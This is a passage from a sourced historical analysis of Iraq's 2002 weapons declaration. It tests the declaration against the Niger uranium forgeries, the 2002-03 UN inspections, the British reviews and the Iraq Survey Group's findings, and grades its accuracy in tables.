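The United States had held the supposed contract for two months when it accused Iraq of the omission. An Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents on 9 October 2002. A State Department analyst soon became suspicious because one of the accompanying papers described a military campaign against the major powers by a group that included Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for most of the 1980s. That paper carried the same stamp as a uranium document. The CIA's nuclear analysts did not get copies until January 2003.

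The IAEA asked for details early that month. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in an interview published on 12 January that he needed "specifics of when and where" from the United States, Britain and others. On 28 January Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium from Africa. The United States gave the IAEA the documents on 4 February, the day before Powell's speech, which did not mention the uranium. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reports that ElBaradei told the Council later in February that the agency had new information and would pursue it.

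IAEA experts compared the documents with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They found faulty letterheads, forged signatures, misspelled words and officials with the wrong titles. The agreement cited an outdated legal provision. Another passage referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday.

In his 7 March speech to the Council, published by the IAEA as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei said that the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded. The CIA accepted this and withdrew the three original reports in early April.

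In the same speech ElBaradei answered Powell's question about the tolerances. Iraq had given the IAEA design papers, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings. Its engineers had first set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Iraq's copies worked badly, and each committee that tried to fix the project changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

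The agency had also investigated magnets, which the Estimate had cited as further evidence of a centrifuge programme. The magnets Iraq bought had gone into missile guidance systems, electricity meters, field telephones and other products. None of the twelve types it declared could serve directly as a centrifuge bearing. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He said inspectors would keep checking, because no verification could remove all uncertainty. Iraq's industrial capacity had deteriorated substantially at most of the sites, which made a hidden revival less likely.

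### The British claim

Britain had made a narrower claim than the United States. Its dossier of September 2002 cited intelligence that Iraq "has sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa, but did not allege a purchase. A December press article on the website of the Global Policy Forum missed this distinction and reported that Britain had accused Iraq of "buying" uranium. The dossier was also more careful about the tubes, noting that there was no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear programme.

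The Butler Review concluded in 2004 that the British claim about uranium was well-founded. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence from several sources that they went there to acquire uranium. This was plausible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. The review added that the forged documents did not undermine Britain's assessment, because Britain had not seen them when it made the assessment.

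This is a reasonable defence of the dossier. The review judged whether the intelligence available at the time supported the claim, and evidence can support a claim that later proves wrong. Iraq itself told the IAEA that one of its officials had visited Niger in February 1999, so the dispute was about the purpose of the trip. If Iraq did ask for uranium, the declaration was incomplete. But the British evidence did not support the existence of the specific agreement described in the forged documents.

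### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme, said that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had visited Niger in 1999 to invite its president to Baghdad. Jafar knew of only one other contact with Niger's government after 1998, which concerned oil. His account does not cover the June 1999 meeting that the former prime minister described, so it does not rule out an unsuccessful approach about uranium. Investigators found a record of one offer of uranium to Iraq, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001. The Iraqi embassy in Nairobi told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions.

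The group also concluded that rockets best explained the tubes, although some of the evidence did not fit easily. Shortly before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality, domestically made tubes for the same rocket, which suggests that it did not need such precise ones. The investigators attributed the tight specifications to poor management and fear. The head of military industry demanded quick results, so engineers tightened the specifications instead of finding out why the rockets were inaccurate. Iraq also had 500 tons of aluminium shafts, 120 millimetres in diameter, that would have suited a centrifuge better than the tubes, but it was using them in the rocket programme.

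Albright (2003), a former IAEA inspector, noted that the official position had moved far by autumn 2003. When David Kay presented the group's first findings that October, he said little about the tubes, and what he did say contrasted sharply with his statements of September 2002.

The declaration's main claim about nuclear weapons was correct. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had done no work on weapons design since 1991, and that its enrichment work had essentially ended that year. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein still hoped to develop a nuclear capability one day, but that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had steadily declined. It did find one real gap in what Iraq had told inspectors about its work before 1991. Iraq had never given the IAEA a full set of the centrifuge documents it obtained from German engineers in the 1980s, and the American list of omissions did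 not mention these documents.

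## What inspectors found between November 2002 and March 2003

The inspectors who returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 could test the declaration by visiting the places it described and looking for others it had left out. If Iraq's main claim was true, they would find civilian industry, short-range missiles and leftovers from the old programmes, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no plants making them. By the time they left on 18 March 2003, they had found no such stocks or plants. They had also established that Iraq had exceeded the UN's limit on missile range and understated its imports of rocket engines.

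### Inspectors, visits and sites

According to the IAEA, UNMOVIC had 100 inspectors in Iraq in late January and the IAEA had 11. A month later, UNMOVIC had 84 while it was rotating its staff. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) counts 731 UNMOVIC visits to 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had seen before. The IAEA made 237 visits to 148 sites. About 30 per cent of UNMOVIC's visits concerned missiles, 28 per cent biological weapons and 22 per cent chemical weapons. Mixed teams made the rest.

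UNSCOM had already inspected most of the sites. Inspectors recorded what each building was for and what it contained, checked the equipment that UNSCOM had tagged, took samples and asked staff about their work. They also visited sites that Iraq had newly declared and sites that foreign governments had named. They gave no notice, and UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. By mid-February they had collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. UNMOVIC's laboratory in Baghdad had screened three-quarters of them, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. Inspectors also searched with ground-penetrating radar and found no underground weapons plants or stores.

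The inspectors' methods were better at detecting a working factory than a stockpile. A factory needs equipment, staff and supplies, and leaves traces that samples may pick up, whereas a few tonnes of agent can be hidden in a truck or buried in the desert. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said that his inspectors knew Iraq's industry well but did "not know every cave and corner".

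### What the intelligence tips produced

Intelligence tips from about a dozen countries gave the inspectors their best chance of finding hidden weapons. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*, inspectors checked around three dozen sites that British and American intelligence had named. In remarks published by the IAEA, Blix said only three tips had led to finds: a stash of nuclear documents, some missile engines and several empty warheads for chemical weapons.

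Inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, largely about using lasers to enrich uranium. Blix (2003) suspected in *An Update on Inspection* that Iraq was keeping papers in private homes to hide them. Iraqi officials said researchers sometimes took their work home.

Britain alone supplied about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites, and UNMOVIC examined nine of the sites at least in part. Inspectors found the missile engines at one and the nuclear documents at another. The rest yielded conventional munitions, a few samples or nothing. The Iraq Inquiry found that by late February British officials were "less confident" about the new targets they were passing on than about some of the earlier ones.

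These failures did not prove that Iraq had no weapons, but they were good evidence that the sources did not know where any were. If each of 36 tips had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a banned stock or plant, and the tips were independent, the chance that all 36 would fail would be about 2 per cent (0.9^36). This rough calculation overstates the evidence, because many reports came from the same few sources and Iraq could have moved things before the inspectors arrived. Blix said in 2010 that the two governments "should have drawn the conclusion that their sources were poor", according to the BBC's *Iraq inquiry*.

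Powell told the Security Council on 5 February that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections. He cited satellite images of a munitions depot showing trucks that analysts had identified as chemical decontamination vehicles. Blix replied nine days later that the two images were taken several weeks apart, and that any movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine. Inspectors following other tips had found Iraq moving conventional weapons around the country.

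### Warheads, shells and a mustard precursor

The table lists the main weapons and equipment that inspectors found or examined.

| Item | Number | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Empty 122 mm rocket warheads for chemical agents | 18 | Inspectors found 14; Iraq then reported 4 |
| 155 mm artillery shells for mustard gas | 14 | UNSCOM had known of them since 1997 |
| Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 litre or less | Inspectors found it |
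| Al Samoud 2 missiles, destroyed by 17 March | 72 | Iraq had declared the missile |
| Volga missile engines imported illegally | 380 | Iraq had declared 131 |
| Rebuilt casting chambers for rocket motors | 2 | Iraq had declared them |
| R-400 bombs dug up, whole or in pieces | 104 | Iraq invited inspectors to watch |

The warheads attracted the most publicity. On 16 January inspectors found twelve at Al Ukhaidhir, a storage depot 170 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraq set up a commission to look for others and reported four at another depot, Al Taji, where inspectors then found two more that it had missed. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* confirms the total of 18. Inspectors examined all of them and found no sign of chemical agent.

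Iraq said it had overlooked the first warheads since 1991, when they were part of a batch of about 2,000. But the bunker was relatively new, so somebody must have moved them there in the previous few years. The declaration was incomplete without them. Still, Iraq had bought or made more than 100,000 warheads of this type. Eighteen empty ones at two depots look more like bad stock-keeping than a hidden arsenal, although nobody could be sure of that in January.

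The mustard shells supported Iraq's account. UNSCOM had found all 14 at a declared site and emptied four before it left, so some reports count 14 shells and others ten. Iraq declared the ten full ones again in October 2002. UNMOVIC drained them in February 2003, found the mustard gas still highly pure, and destroyed it. Its reports list different amounts of thiodiglycol, one litre in February and half a litre in May, but both are laboratory quantities.

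UNMOVIC also found parts that did not appear in the declaration, including pieces of an unusual 81-millimetre rocket warhead and a mould for a 200-millimetre one. Some resembled parts of Iraq's known chemical warheads, but the inspectors had to leave before they could establish their purpose. These may have been further omissions. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq was making banned munitions or had recently done so.

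### The missiles and their engines

Iraq had largely reported its clearest violation itself. In Iraqi tests the Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit, and Blix reported that Iraq's other new missile, the Al Fatah, had reached 161. Iraqi officials assured him that the finished missiles would stay within the limit. UNMOVIC consulted experts from six countries, who met in New York on 10 and 11 February. Using Iraq's own data, they concluded unanimously that the Al Samoud 2 could exceed the limit. The missile was also 760 millimetres wide, although UNSCOM had told Iraq in 1994 to keep its missiles under 600.

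The test data were therefore true, but the claim that the missile was permitted was false. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March, and Iraq did so. According to the IAEA (2003), Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads by 17 March, the last day of inspections. Blix later told the Council that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed. The 72 presumably include training missiles and others that had not reached the armed forces.

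This was real disarmament. On 7 March, Blix said, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks" (CNN, *Transcript of Blix's U.N. presentation*, 2003). Iraq also destroyed two casting chambers, which it had rebuilt after UNSCOM destroyed them in the 1990s. The experts had found that the chambers could produce motors for missiles with ranges far above 150 kilometres.

Iraq was less honest about the engines. The Al Samoud 2 used engines from the Volga, an anti-aircraft missile also known as the SA-2. Iraq declared that it had imported 131 of them, but inspectors then found 231, and UNMOVIC put the total imported at 380. The published figures do not fully explain that total, because 131 and 231 add up to only 362 even if no engine was counted twice. Still, Iraq had declared only about a third of the engines it imported, which was the clearest false statement about its recent work that the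 inspectors uncovered. Blix reported that illegal imports for the missile programme had continued into December 2002, the month of the declaration.

American intelligence had been right that Iraq was deploying missiles that exceeded the limit. *Case Study* calls this "just about the only thing" American intelligence got right. The violation showed that Iraq would still break UN rules to get a better conventional weapon. But it was weak evidence that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, and inspectors had found no such agents or plants for making them.

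The British dossier had also claimed that Iraq kept up to 20 older, longer-range missiles of the Scud family. Once the war began, reporters asked Blix whether Iraq was firing missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He said the Americans had told him they had seen no Scuds. He thought Iraq had fired the Al Fatah, with a range of about 150 kilometres "or a wee bit over", according to UN News (2003). UNMOVIC never had time to rule on whether the Al Fatah was legal.

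### The drones

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq was developing drones probably intended to deliver biological agents. Iraq declared drones, including the converted L-29 training jet, but denied that they had anything to do with chemical or biological weapons. Inspectors visited several sites to measure the drones and assess their range. They confirmed that Iraq had built some that could fly without a remote pilot, but could not tell whether Iraq meant them to carry weapons.

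Under UNMOVIC's draft work programme of March 2003, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?* (2003), Iraq still had to hand over flight records, details of the control systems and the names of foreign suppliers. It also had to explain why it had declared that it never produced a device for spraying chemical agents, when a December 1990 letter from its chemical weapons establishment indicated that it had successfully developed a spray tank. If the letter was accurate, Iraq had made a false statement about its work before the Gulf War, but the letter was not evidence of what the drones of 2002 were for.

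In December 2002, the United States listed Iraq's denial about drones as an omission from its declaration. The denial was still unverified in March 2003. After the war, the Silberman-Robb Commission listed the judgment about drones among those that were "all wrong".

### Iraq's late evidence

Iraq became more active from late January. It broadened the search of the commission that had looked for warheads to cover any banned item, and set up a second commission, under a former oil minister, to search offices and private homes for documents. In February it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list, but told the Council on 7 March that if Iraq still knew so precisely who had done the work, it must surely also have records of how much they had destroyed.

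The most useful physical evidence came from the Al Aziziyah firing range, where Iraq said it had destroyed its biological bombs. Earlier inspectors had considered part of the site too dangerous to examine fully. Iraq now dug up eight intact R-400 bombs and pieces of 96 more. Laboratories tested liquid from two of the intact bombs and found anthrax DNA and the chemical Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. This evidence supported Iraq's account of how it had destroyed these bombs but could not show how many Iraq had made.

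The same difficulty applied to Iraq's proposal to measure the anthrax and VX ingredients it had poured into the ground in 1991. Blix said his experts were "not very hopeful" about measuring them so many years later. Even an exact measurement would not have shown whether Iraq had destroyed everything, because UNMOVIC would still have needed to know how much Iraq had produced.

Witnesses could have helped confirm or refute Iraq's declaration. By 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews, and all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on speaking at the government's monitoring office. Others later demanded a tape recording, and Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing forbidden. By the time UNMOVIC left, it had requested 54 private interviews and held 14, most of them in March. It had not reached the people who had helped destroy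 the anthrax.

Tony Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that, according to intelligence received in December 2002, Saddam Hussein had said he would treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Blair took this as a sign that Saddam was hiding his intention to restart the weapons programmes. The inquiry pointed out that Iraq's government had other reasons to keep its scientists away from foreigners, because it faced invasion and was convinced that earlier inspectors had spied on it. The refusals were a failure to cooperate, but they were not evidence of what the scientists knew.

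### How Blix's assessment shifted

Blix gave his harshest assessment on 27 January, when he told the Council that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". He contrasted it with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors. Iraq was letting inspectors into sites but offering little evidence, and it had refused to guarantee the safety of American U-2 surveillance planes flying for UNMOVIC. He said the warheads might be leftovers or "the tip of a submerged iceberg". He also said that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

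By 14 February, Iraq had accepted the flights, and three scientists had given private interviews that Blix called informative. He reported that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, only empty munitions. He still described Iraq's failure to provide new evidence in the declaration as perhaps the most important problem.

On 7 March Blix reported "an acceleration of initiatives" since the end of January. Resolution 1441 required immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Blix said Iraq had tried to attach conditions but had not persisted. Its latest steps could count as active, or even "proactive", he said, but after three or four months they were not immediate. He added that nobody yet knew how many questions these steps would answer.

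His private opinion was changing too, but only partly. According to Arab American News, he told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that he had at first believed Iraq had banned weapons, and began to doubt it after January 2003 as Iraq cooperated more and the suspected sites proved empty. Yet by his own account to the inquiry, he told Blair in February 2003 that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, though perhaps not many. He warned that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. Blair answered that the intelligence was clear.

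### What more time could have settled

Blix told the Council on 7 March that resolving the main questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated actively. UNMOVIC's draft work programme explains why. Inspectors could destroy a missile within days of Iraq handing it over, but they might need documents, laboratory tests and interviews to verify that something no longer existed.

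With a few more months, UNMOVIC would probably have settled several matters. It could have finished destroying the missiles and their engines, tested the Al Fatah and examined the drones' flight records. Iraq had also repaired and reinstalled eight pieces of chemical equipment, and UNMOVIC had decided that Iraq should destroy them, but the inspectors left before this happened. More visits to sites named by intelligence would have further tested how reliable the sources were. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

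More time would have done less to resolve the old gaps in Iraq's accounts. However often inspectors visited, they could not recreate burned records or measure exactly what had soaked into the ground. The UN Security Council's *4768th meeting* (2003) records Blix saying in his last briefing, in June, that the inspections had not shortened the long list of items unaccounted for. Interviews might have shortened it, but he acknowledged that fear of the regime made all of them less credible. For example, the scientists who had secretly dumped anthrax near Saddam's palace would have had to confess it while he was still in power.

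Blix told the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that UNMOVIC still could not rule out surviving weapons in March 2003. He did not conclude that there were none until the end of May, after the occupying forces had questioned many Iraqis and offered rewards without getting a single lead to a weapons store. Inspectors could not have gathered that evidence under Saddam's government.

But the inspectors could be useful without proving that every old shell was gone. Blix argued that their presence would deter Iraq from restarting its programmes, and UN resolutions required monitoring to continue after disarmament. However, Iraq had let the inspectors in under threat, and Blix acknowledged on 7 March that its readiness to open its sites might well be due to "strong outside pressure". Keeping the inspections going could have meant keeping up that pressure for years.

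### The missing reassessment

British officials could have changed their assessment without waiting for certainty. The Butler Review found it surprising that neither policymakers nor intelligence agencies formally re-examined the intelligence as inspections kept producing negative results. In a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, the review said they seemed to have presumed the intelligence was right and blamed the lack of evidence on Iraqi deception and weak inspections.

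The JIC made its judgments about Iraq's weapons in September 2002. Nobody asked the committee to revisit them, and it did not propose to do so itself. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Blix's report of 14 February 2003 might have prompted a review, and that his report of 7 March "certainly should have".

The inquiry accepted that British officials had some grounds for suspicion. Iraq had often lied before, and the discovery that it was breaking the missile rules may have strengthened their confidence in the rest of the intelligence. This helps explain why they kept their view, but not why they never tested it. In a March review, they could have kept their judgment on missiles and lowered their confidence in the claims about chemical and biological stocks, since the inspections had supported only the former.

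John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, noticed in January that Iraq did not seem worried about leaks, although thousands of people would have known about the concealment. He attributed this to the regime's "brutal discipline". On 17 March, the last day of inspections, he told Downing Street that UNMOVIC's failure to find significant chemical or biological weapons was "disappointing" but "not wholly unexpected". Intelligence received that day indicated that Saddam had not asked about chemical weapons or ordered anyone to reassemble them. British officials took this as a sign that he was still hiding them.

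## What the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion

After the invasion, the United States and its allies could search Iraq without asking its government for access. In June 2003 they set up the Iraq Survey Group, which included Americans, Britons and Australians. An American general, Keith Dayton, commanded it. David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector, directed the hunt for weapons and reported to George Tenet, the director of the CIA. Published counts of the staff range from over 1,200 experts, in the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), to 1,700 people, in JURIST's *Latest WMD report finds no evidence Iraq weapons transferred to Syria* (2005).

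The Iraq Survey Group could question people whom UN inspectors had never been able to interview freely, including captured ministers, weapons scientists and Saddam Hussein. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* says that analysts gave senior prisoners written "homework" and checked their answers against captured papers. When they showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a document about his part in allocating oil contracts, he described the corruption in detail.

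Many prisoners expected to face trial, so they had reason to play down what they knew. Some blamed people who had died or fled, or told interrogators only what the interrogators already knew. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) reports that the team's last papers also criticised the American side for detaining the wrong people and using "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators. But prisoners could also hope to gain by revealing a hidden stockpile, and none of them revealed one.

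In his *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, Kay (2003) told Congress that Iraq had about 130 known ammunition depots, which held some 600,000 tons of munitions. His teams had not yet examined about 120 of them. Iraq had often stored chemical shells unmarked among ordinary ones, which made the search harder. The team never searched the whole arsenal, but it inspected the sites most likely to hold chemical weapons and investigated 11 major depots with suspected links to such weapons. It found that there had been no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, which analysts had considered the strongest case.

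Looters and Iraqi officials had destroyed much of the other evidence. In the basement of the Revolutionary Command Council's headquarters, investigators found smashed hard drives and small piles of ash among unburned shelves. Kay concluded that someone had chosen what to destroy, since a thief would have taken the computers to sell. In July 2003 a team at Abu Ghraib prison found burned papers that were still warm. Nobody could tell what most of the lost files had contained, though some burned binders at another site seemed to have held financial and intelligence records.

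The Iraq Survey Group was free to go anywhere, but looting, the insurgency and witnesses too frightened to talk often made that access useless. Kerr noted in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) that the group's final report described its ability to gather information as "in most ways more limited" than that of the UN inspectors.

### Kay's findings and resignation

On 2 October 2003 Kay told Congress that his team had found no weapons stocks but could not yet say that none existed. He said it had found "dozens of WMD-related program activities" that Iraq had concealed from the UN. These included secret laboratories, a vial of live botulinum bacteria in a scientist's home, designs for missiles with a range of 1,000 kilometres, and attempts to buy missile technology from North Korea. Iraqis had also admitted testing a drone to a range of 500 kilometres.

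The missile designs and the drone test on Kay's list were things Iraq had done, but other items showed only what Iraq might have been able to do. For example, he called the laboratories "suitable for" continuing chemical and biological research, which left open whether anyone had used them for it. He also said that nothing ruled out a biological use for the two trailers found that spring, a possibility the team later rejected.

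Kay resigned in January 2004. On 28 January he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we were all wrong, probably in my judgement". In the same testimony, which the Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD* (2016) reproduces in part, he said that Iraq had clearly violated resolution 1441 and that his team had found hundreds of activities Iraq should have reported. These statements are compatible, because a government without banned weapons can still hide laboratories and missile plans.

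Kay also predicted that some ambiguity would never be resolved and blamed much of it on the failure to secure Iraq's sites when Baghdad fell. His successor, Charles Duelfer, complained that Kay's testimony had angered the staff in Iraq and given Iraqis less reason to come forward.

### Duelfer's report and a score for the declaration

Duelfer had been deputy head of UNSCOM from 1993 to 2000. His report, dated 30 September 2004, filled three volumes but had no executive summary, because he did not want to tell readers what to think. His team judged that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed making either or made a concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme.

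The British government accepted most of the Iraq Survey Group's findings but rejected three, all on nuclear matters. One was that Iraq had not sought uranium from Africa. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament that Britain had not been able to share all its intelligence on that subject with the group.

The table rates the declaration's accuracy against what the team and the UN inspectors found. "Undetermined" means Iraq's account was still unverified after the war. The declaration's account of what Iraq held at the time is judged by whether Iraq had weapons that it controlled and could use. Anything else it should have listed counts as an omission.

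| | Present holdings in December 2002 | Past history | Activity since 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Incomplete: no stockpile, but thousands of lost munitions missing from the list | Undetermined: the figures for shells and bombs never added up | Incomplete: no sign of weapons production, but secret laboratories left out |
| Biological | Incomplete: no weapons found, but an official had kept seed stocks | False: Iraq lied about how it disposed of its anthrax | Incomplete: no weapons programme found, but secret laboratories left out |
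| Nuclear | True: no weapons | Incomplete: Iraq withheld centrifuge documents | True: no concerted effort to restart the programme |
| Missiles | False: Iraq understated its engine imports and called an illegal missile legal | True: no evidence that any Scuds survived after 1991 | Incomplete: several research projects left out |

Only three of the twelve cells are true, although Iraq's central claim was correct. A single missing item makes an account incomplete, so the score is a poor measure of how serious each fault was. The seed stocks could have helped Iraq restart a biological programme, but they were not weapons.

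None of the eleven charges the United States made in December 2002 mentioned the laboratories or the seed stocks. The charge about missile fuels was closer to the truth, although Iraq no longer had any Scud-type missiles. Kay reported that until at least the end of 2001 Iraq had secretly kept the ability to make a propellant useful only for such missiles, and that scientists had orders to hide this from the UN.

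The declaration was also a useful source on some subjects. Duelfer's team cited it for the origins of the chemical programme, which began when army officers asked in 1971 for permission to make small quantities of agent. The team also said it contained new details about Iraq's missiles, missile plants and small drones.

### Saddam's intention to resume

Duelfer's report concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his banned weapons after UN sanctions ended and the economy recovered. He planned to concentrate on ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran, and hoped to develop a nuclear capability gradually. The team found no comparable interest in biological weapons, a subject that seems to have disappeared from presidential-level discussion from the mid-1990s.

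The evidence for this intention came largely from Saddam's subordinates. The team found no written plan and no group of officials working on one. It reported that his lieutenants knew what he wanted from their long association with him and from his "infrequent, but firm, verbal comments". Several senior Iraqis said they had assumed he would restart the nuclear programme after sanctions ended.

Kay reported that, according to a senior military official, Saddam had asked in 2001 or 2002 how long it would take to make new chemical weapons and was told six months for mustard gas. In mid-2002 Saddam's son Uday asked for chemical weapons for his militia, and an expert estimated two months for mustard gas and two years for sarin. These questions support the view that the family was still interested in chemical weapons. They also suggest that it had none, since people with a hidden stockpile would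 have had less need to ask.

After the report came out, the British and American governments emphasised Saddam's intentions. Tony Blair's adviser told Condoleezza Rice that they should present the missing stockpiles as "yesterday's story". Blair told Parliament that anyone who cited the Survey Group on stockpiles must also accept its finding that Saddam "retained the intent and the capability". It was fair to ask critics to accept both findings, but in December 2002 the two governments had accused Iraq of having weapons and programmes, and resolution 1441 did not require Iraq to declare Saddam's intentions.

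The intention would have mattered if Iraq had soon been free to act on it. Duelfer told the Senate that sanctions had been in "free fall" until the attacks of 11 September 2001 halted the decline. Kerr objected that nobody was seriously discussing lifting them just before the war, when opponents of the invasion wanted to keep both sanctions and inspections. Kay thought the UN monitoring due to continue after disarmament would have detected a revived nuclear programme or large-scale missile production, but not small-scale cheating on chemical or biological weapons.

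### The intelligence service's laboratories

The laboratories are the best example of recent work that Iraq should have declared but did not. The Iraq Survey Group's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program Annex A* traces them to a directorate of the Iraqi Intelligence Service called M16. Between 1991 and 2003, M16's chemical preparation division worked at five sites in turn, the last a house in Baghdad. Fear of UN inspectors explains some of the secrecy. A document from 1999 listed fewer than a dozen employees.

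The division developed poisons to kill or disable individuals, tested them on animals and checked whether they changed the look or smell of food. Two witnesses said that a scientist there made at least two kilograms of ricin, a plant poison, in 1992, but a third said he made only a few milligrams. A former officer claimed that the service used ricin in assassinations in 1993. The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* adds that a secret team experimented on people and killed them, apparently until the mid-1990s.

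Investigators also heard of plans for chemical weapons. A former scientist said the service opened one laboratory in 2000 to make nitrogen mustard, a blister agent, but never obtained the ingredients. A former officer described a plan to put sarin and mustard gas into perfume sprayers and ship them to Europe and the United States. Investigators could not corroborate either plan, and the witnesses said nobody carried them out. The team judged the laboratories too small to be part of a programme for weapons of mass destruction. This judgment is plausible but not certain, because Iraqis had cleared out or looted many of the sites before investigators arrived.

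Iraq still had to declare the laboratories under resolution 1441, whatever their purpose. UN inspectors had never heard of them. The Iraqi officials who dealt with the inspectors knew at least a little about them. In 1997 or 1998 one of these officials went to an M16 site and could not get in, but he recognised people from the intelligence service and concluded that they were doing biological research.

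### Did the weapons go to Syria?

One explanation for the missing weapons was that Iraq had sent them to Syria before the war. Syria had helped Iraq evade sanctions, and the team received reports that suspicious material had left Iraq by truck or in other shipments. It also had evidence that a Syrian security officer had raised the possibility of working together on banned weapons.

A working group spent several months on the reports of a Syrian connection and considered them credible enough to investigate further. On 8 November 2004 a suicide bomber attacked a convoy taking Duelfer to a meeting about the connection, and killed two American soldiers. The team then stopped its field missions and so left some leads unexamined.

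The final papers, written by March 2005 and published that April, called the results inconclusive. The team judged it "unlikely" that the Iraqi government had transferred banned weapons material to Syria, but could not rule out that individuals had moved limited amounts unofficially. No senior Iraqi in custody admitted direct knowledge of a transfer. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraqi WMD Move Themsevles, Maybe to Syria* (2005) criticized American newspapers for blurring the difference between official and unofficial transfers. One headline said that the CIA could not rule out a move to Syria, and another said that there was no evidence Syria had hidden Iraqi arms.

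The case against a large transfer is stronger than the word "inconclusive" suggests. Iraq could have moved a stockpile in 2003 only if it still had one, and the team had already found good evidence that it did not. Duelfer also argued in a television interview that someone would have told investigators about a large transfer, according to Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* (2005).

### The old chemical munitions

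From May 2004 the team recovered 53 chemical munitions, all apparently made before the Gulf War. The most worrying was a 152-millimetre sarin shell that insurgents had turned into a roadside bomb near Baghdad airport. It was an old prototype of a binary shell, which keeps two chemicals apart until it is fired, when they mix to form the nerve agent. The team measured a sarin concentration of 40 per cent, but the roadside explosion did not give the chemicals time to mix properly. The bombers may have mistaken the shell for an ordinary explosive one.

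Most of the others, 41 rockets, came from a depot at Khamisiyah. American troops had blown up bunkers there in 1991 without knowing that they contained chemical weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program Annex F*, 350 to 400 rockets were still unaccounted for and had almost certainly been left in a demolished building. The team thought looters had later thrown them into nearby heaps of earth. Other shells may have been mixed with ordinary ammunition when Iraq moved them forward for the war.

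Troops kept finding more chemical munitions. Assessments that the US Army Intelligence and Security Command (2014) released to The New York Times put the total found since May 2004 at 501 by September 2006, 4,573 by March 2009 and 4,996 by March 2011. These figures include munitions that Iraq had never filled. Of the last 420, only 27 were still in good enough condition to hold chemical agent.

Old munitions could still hurt people. In October 2014 The New York Times reported that it had found 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been exposed to nerve agent or mustard gas from these munitions since the invasion.

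National Review published declassified points about the first 500 munitions found, which some supporters of the war took as proof that Iraq had kept its weapons. The munitions proved that chemical weapons remained in Iraq, but they were scattered, mostly in poor condition and made before the Gulf War. American intelligence had described renewed production and a large stockpile. In an assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, British analysts said that about 545 recovered sarin rocket warheads were not evidence of a plan to keep usable weapons, and that poor accounting, loss or abandonment could explain them.

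The largest known remnants were at Muthanna, the former centre of Iraq's chemical weapons programme. UNSCOM had sealed bunkers there in the 1990s because their contents were too dangerous to remove. The UN therefore knew about the bunkers long before 2002, and they are not evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. When Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, it declared two of them, one of which held the remains of about 2,500 sarin rockets. Islamic State fighters seized the site in June 2014, and Iraqi forces later recovered it. In March 2018 the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, announced that Iraq had finished destroying its chemical weapons remnants.

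Whether the scattered shells make the declaration false depends on what counts as having a weapon. If any surviving chemical munition on Iraqi soil counts, Iraq's statement that it had none was false, even if no official knew where the shells were. If only weapons that a state controls and can use count, the statement was true as far as anyone has established, but the missing shells made the declaration incomplete. The second definition fits the 2002 dispute better, because the United States and Britain were accusing Iraq of keeping an arsenal.

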